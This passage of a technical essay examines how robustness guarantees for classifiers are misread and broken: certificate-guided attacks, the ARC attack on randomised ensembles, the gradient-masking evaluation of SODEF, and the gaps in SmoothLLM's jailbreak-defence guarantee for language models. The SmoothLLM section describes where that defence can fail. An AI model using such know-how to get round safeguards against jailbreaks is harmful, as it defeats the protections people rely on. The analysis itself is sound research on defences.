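Wrong labels on attacked images received certificates more often than correct labels on unmodified images. The last column may include images that the networks misclassified before the attack.

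None of this changes the networks' certified accuracy, which concerns perturbations of the test images within the stated radius. Ghiasi and colleagues write that such an attack "does not invalidate the certificates produced by certifiable systems". They present the attack as a warning against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct. Protection against these changes requires a threat model that includes them, so a tighter ℓ2 or ℓ∞ proof would not help.

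### Certificates that help an attacker search

An attacker can also use a certificate to learn where not to look. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a two-stage search for smaller adversarial examples.

1. At each point, compute the certified radius and step just beyond it, since no adversarial example can lie inside.
2. Once the label has changed, compute the certified radius of the new image and move almost that far back towards the original. The label is certain to stay wrong. Repeat until the steps become negligible.

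Suppose the first adversarial example is 1.0 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.3. The attacker can move it 0.29 closer without testing any point in between, which reduces the perturbation to 0.71.

The table compares this search with PGD as attacks on smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.5. The last two columns cover only the images on which each attack succeeded.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median ℓ2 size | Typical distance beyond the certified radius |
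|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certificate-guided | 90% | 2.02 | 82% |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certificate-guided | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
| ImageNet | Certificate-guided | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% |

The improvement on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is modest. The ImageNet figures overstate the improvement because the guided search failed on more images, and those were probably harder to attack.

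The same numbers show how tight the certificates are. For a typical CIFAR-10 image that the guided search could attack, the nearest adversarial example is between 1 and 1.56 times the certified radius away, so the certified radius is at least 64% of the true distance.

Cullen and colleagues say that their attack doesn't compromise any individual image's certificate. But they call the security that certificates provide illusory if an attacker knows the certificates, and they recommend keeping both the certificates and the class probabilities secret. Secrecy could slow an attacker who sees only the outputs, but it makes no difference under the usual white-box threat model, where the attacker has the network and can compute the certificates.

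### A random choice between two networks

A randomised ensemble picks one of several classifiers at random for each input, so an attacker can't know which one to fool. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters* that, for any single classifier h₁, there is an ensemble that does strictly better against its own optimal attacker than h₁ does against its own. The ensemble uses h₁ with a suitable probability α, and otherwise uses h₂, the best possible classifier for the images that an optimal attacker of h₁ would produce.

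This theorem assumes a weaker attacker than usual. In one version, the attacker gains 1 for causing a mistake but loses λ for altering an image. The theorem requires α to be greater than both λ and 1 − λ. An alteration that fools only h₂ gains the attacker 1 − α on average, which is less than the penalty λ, so the attacker has no reason to make it. The usual attacker faces no penalty, so λ = 0. No α below 1 then meets the condition, and this version of the theorem gives no guarantee.

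In practice, Pinot and colleagues trained the first network adversarially and the second on images that fooled the first. Their ensemble chose between the two with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. For the theorem to cover those weights, λ would have to be between 0.2 and 0.8. The second network is also only an approximation of the best possible h₂. Even so, they wrote that the theorem ensures the ensemble performs at least as well as its first classifier. They acknowledged that their method gives no certified accuracy.

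As evidence, they reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD at radius 0.031, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. PGD followed the gradient of the ensemble's average loss, the standard way to attack a randomised defence. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that this attack can miss adversarial examples even when every classifier is linear.

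For example, suppose an input has two coordinates and the attacker can move it by an ℓ2 distance of 1. Classifier A fails if the first coordinate rises by at least 0.9, and classifier B fails if the second does. The ensemble uses each classifier half the time. The average loss is highest along the diagonal, so PGD raises both coordinates by 0.71 and fools neither classifier. Raising one coordinate by 1 would fool one classifier and reduce expected accuracy to 50%.

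Dbouk and Shanbhag designed ARC, an attack that targets an ensemble's classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. They proved that ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, provided the classifiers are linear and all classify the original input correctly. They then retrained Pinot and colleagues' ensembles with five network architectures. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

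| Network | Single network, PGD | Ensemble, PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Under ARC, every ensemble did worse than the single adversarially trained network did under PGD. The first and last columns use different attacks, but Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied how often the ensemble used each network, testing with ARC alone. The ensemble was most robust when it always used the first network, so adding the second did not improve robustness.

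The PGD results already contained a warning sign. Ten random restarts should have made the attack stronger, but the ResNet-20 ensemble's accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.95% because the restarts found points that had a higher average loss but fooled the ensemble less often.

A later theorem explains when two networks are better than one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider the images for which an attacker could fool either network but has no perturbation that fools both. Let P be the probability of such an image, and let η₁ and η₂ be the two networks' robust errors. The ensemble can beat both networks exactly when

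P > |η₁ − η₂|

The best choice is then to use each network half the time, which gives a robust error of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. If both networks have a robust error of 50% and P is 20%, the ensemble's robust error is 40%.

In Pinot and colleagues' method, the second network has a robust error of 100%. If the first network's robust error is 50%, randomisation helps only if P exceeds 50%. But P can't be higher than the first network's robust error, so randomisation can't help. Their theorem is still correct, because it assumes an attacker who is penalised for every change, but it was a mistake to rely on it for attackers without that penalty.

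### Stability without a stated radius

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) introduces SODEF, a defence based on dynamical systems theory. SODEF inserts a layer near the end of a network that changes the image's features z over time according to a differential equation, dz/dt = f(z). A point where f is zero is an equilibrium. If it is stable, small disturbances around it die out. For example, if f(z) = −z, a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to 0.0007 by time 5.

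If every image's features were at a stable equilibrium, the layer would suppress any small enough disturbance. Kang and colleagues prove that the features cannot all be at stable equilibria when they are spread continuously over a region. The function f would have to be zero throughout the region, so its derivatives would be zero too, and nothing would pull a disturbed point back.

They therefore require the conditions to hold only on average. Their Theorem 4 shows that, under mild assumptions, some function meets these conditions, and that with a further assumption each class can have at least one stable equilibrium. It doesn't show that training finds such a function. Even if training does, some points can be unstable while the average meets the conditions. In one dimension, for example, a slope of −3 at half the points and +1 at the rest averages −1, but a disturbance at a slope of +1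 grows about 148-fold by time 5.

The theory also does not establish how large a change to the image the layer can withstand. Stability guarantees only that some radius exists around an equilibrium, and that radius applies to the features, not the pixels.

Kang and colleagues reported the following CIFAR-10 accuracies at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 after adding SODEF to a TRADES network that Pang and colleagues had trained.

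| Attack | TRADES | TRADES with SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| AutoAttack | 53.69% | 57.76% |

These results already suggested gradient masking, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the strongest of the four individual attacks on SODEF but the weakest on the TRADES network.

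Kang and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, in which they made adversarial images for the TRADES network and tested them on SODEF. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found that this test was flawed because most of the transferred images were unmodified. AutoAttack returns the original image by default when it fails to fool the network it is attacking, and the TRADES network resisted most attacks.

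Croce and colleagues instead ran Auto-PGD on the TRADES network with three losses and kept every perturbed image, whether or not it fooled that network. On 1,000 test images, SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, while the TRADES network alone scored 53.9% under AutoAttack. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the figures were 58.2% and 59.1%. The differences are too small to show that SODEF made the network less robust, but the reported gain had disappeared, and SODEF doubled the running time. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) likewise found that SODEF didn't improve on its base network's worst-case accuracy.

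The outcome was typical of defences that do extra computation on each input. Croce and colleagues tested nine such defences. Five started from an already robust network, and none of the five improved on its starting network.

### An assumption about prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to language models to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses.

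The guarantee assumes that the adversarial text added to a request is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters have changed and works whenever fewer have. The probability that the vote stops the jailbreak then follows from how many changes are likely to fall within that text. Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption and support it with measurements in which small random changes greatly reduced the success of known jailbreaks.

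A large reduction is not the same as zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured success rates against the number of changed characters on two 7-billion-parameter models, and conclude that the assumption rarely holds in practice. The rates fell gradually. In one case, the fitted curve for k changed characters was

0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This never falls below 1.3%, so no value of k meets the original condition.

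They replace it with a weaker one, that the text works with probability at most ε after at least k changes. For the curve above, six changes are enough for ε = 0.05. In their example, 100 of the prompt's 240 characters are adversarial, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. At least six changes fall within the adversarial text 98% of the time, so each copy is harmless with probability at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. A vote over ten copies then stops the jailbreak more than 99.99% of the time.

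That calculation requires ε to hold for the particular prompt, but the fitted curve gives an average over many prompts. An average of 5% could mean that each prompt works in 5% of its copies, in which case the vote almost always stops it. It could also mean that 5% of prompts work in every copy. The vote would never stop those, so the defence would succeed on 95% of prompts overall.

A new kind of jailbreak could also have a different ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say the condition needs testing for each type of attack and model, and that their fitted curves may not carry over to others. They also assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence's random changes. Their certificate is more realistic than the original, but it still depends on how past attacks behaved, whereas an image certificate from smoothing or convex relaxation covers every perturbation within its radius.

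### Certificates that still hold

The Shadow Attack and the certificate-guided search both succeeded by moving outside the certified radius, so neither refuted a certificate from smoothing or convex relaxation. The known false certificates come from rounding, coding errors or the small failure rate that smoothing allows.

The ResNet-20 ensemble's robust accuracy of 61.10% fell by 20 points when someone found a better attack. The large CROWN-IBP networks averaged only 28.83% certified accuracy at 8/255, but if the verifier is sound, no later attack within that radius can push their accuracy below that average.

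### Where TRADES belongs

The TRADES theorem and the theory behind SODEF each inspired a training penalty, but neither guarantees that training will produce a robust network. Unlike the SODEF theory, the TRADES theorem bounds robust error itself and covers the usual attacker, who is not penalised for altering images. Apart from the missing condition on the loss, the theorem still holds.

The trained networks have also held up better in further tests than the ensembles and SODEF. The table shows each reported gain in CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack and the gain that remained after those tests.

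| Defence | Compared with | Reported gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised ensemble, ResNet-20 | One adversarially trained network | 15.4 points | −5.0 points |
| SODEF | The same TRADES network without it | 4.1 points | −1.7 points |
| TRADES | Ordinary training | 56.6 points | 52.9 points |
| TRADES | Adversarial training | 9.6 points | At most 0.9 points |

The third row assumes that ordinary training gives 0% accuracy under attack, as Pinot and colleagues measured at the same radius. TRADES kept 93% of its gain over that baseline. Most of its lead over adversarial training disappeared after Pang and colleagues tuned the older method. Dbouk and Shanbhag still listed TRADES in 2023 among the strong defences that remained unbroken, but they called the robustness of such defences unsatisfactory.

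That record comes from years of attacks on particular networks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will continue. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a radius for any image, so it is a mistake to read "theoretical guarantees" in the TRADES paper as applying to individual images. People make a similar mistake when they take a certificate as proof that a label is correct.
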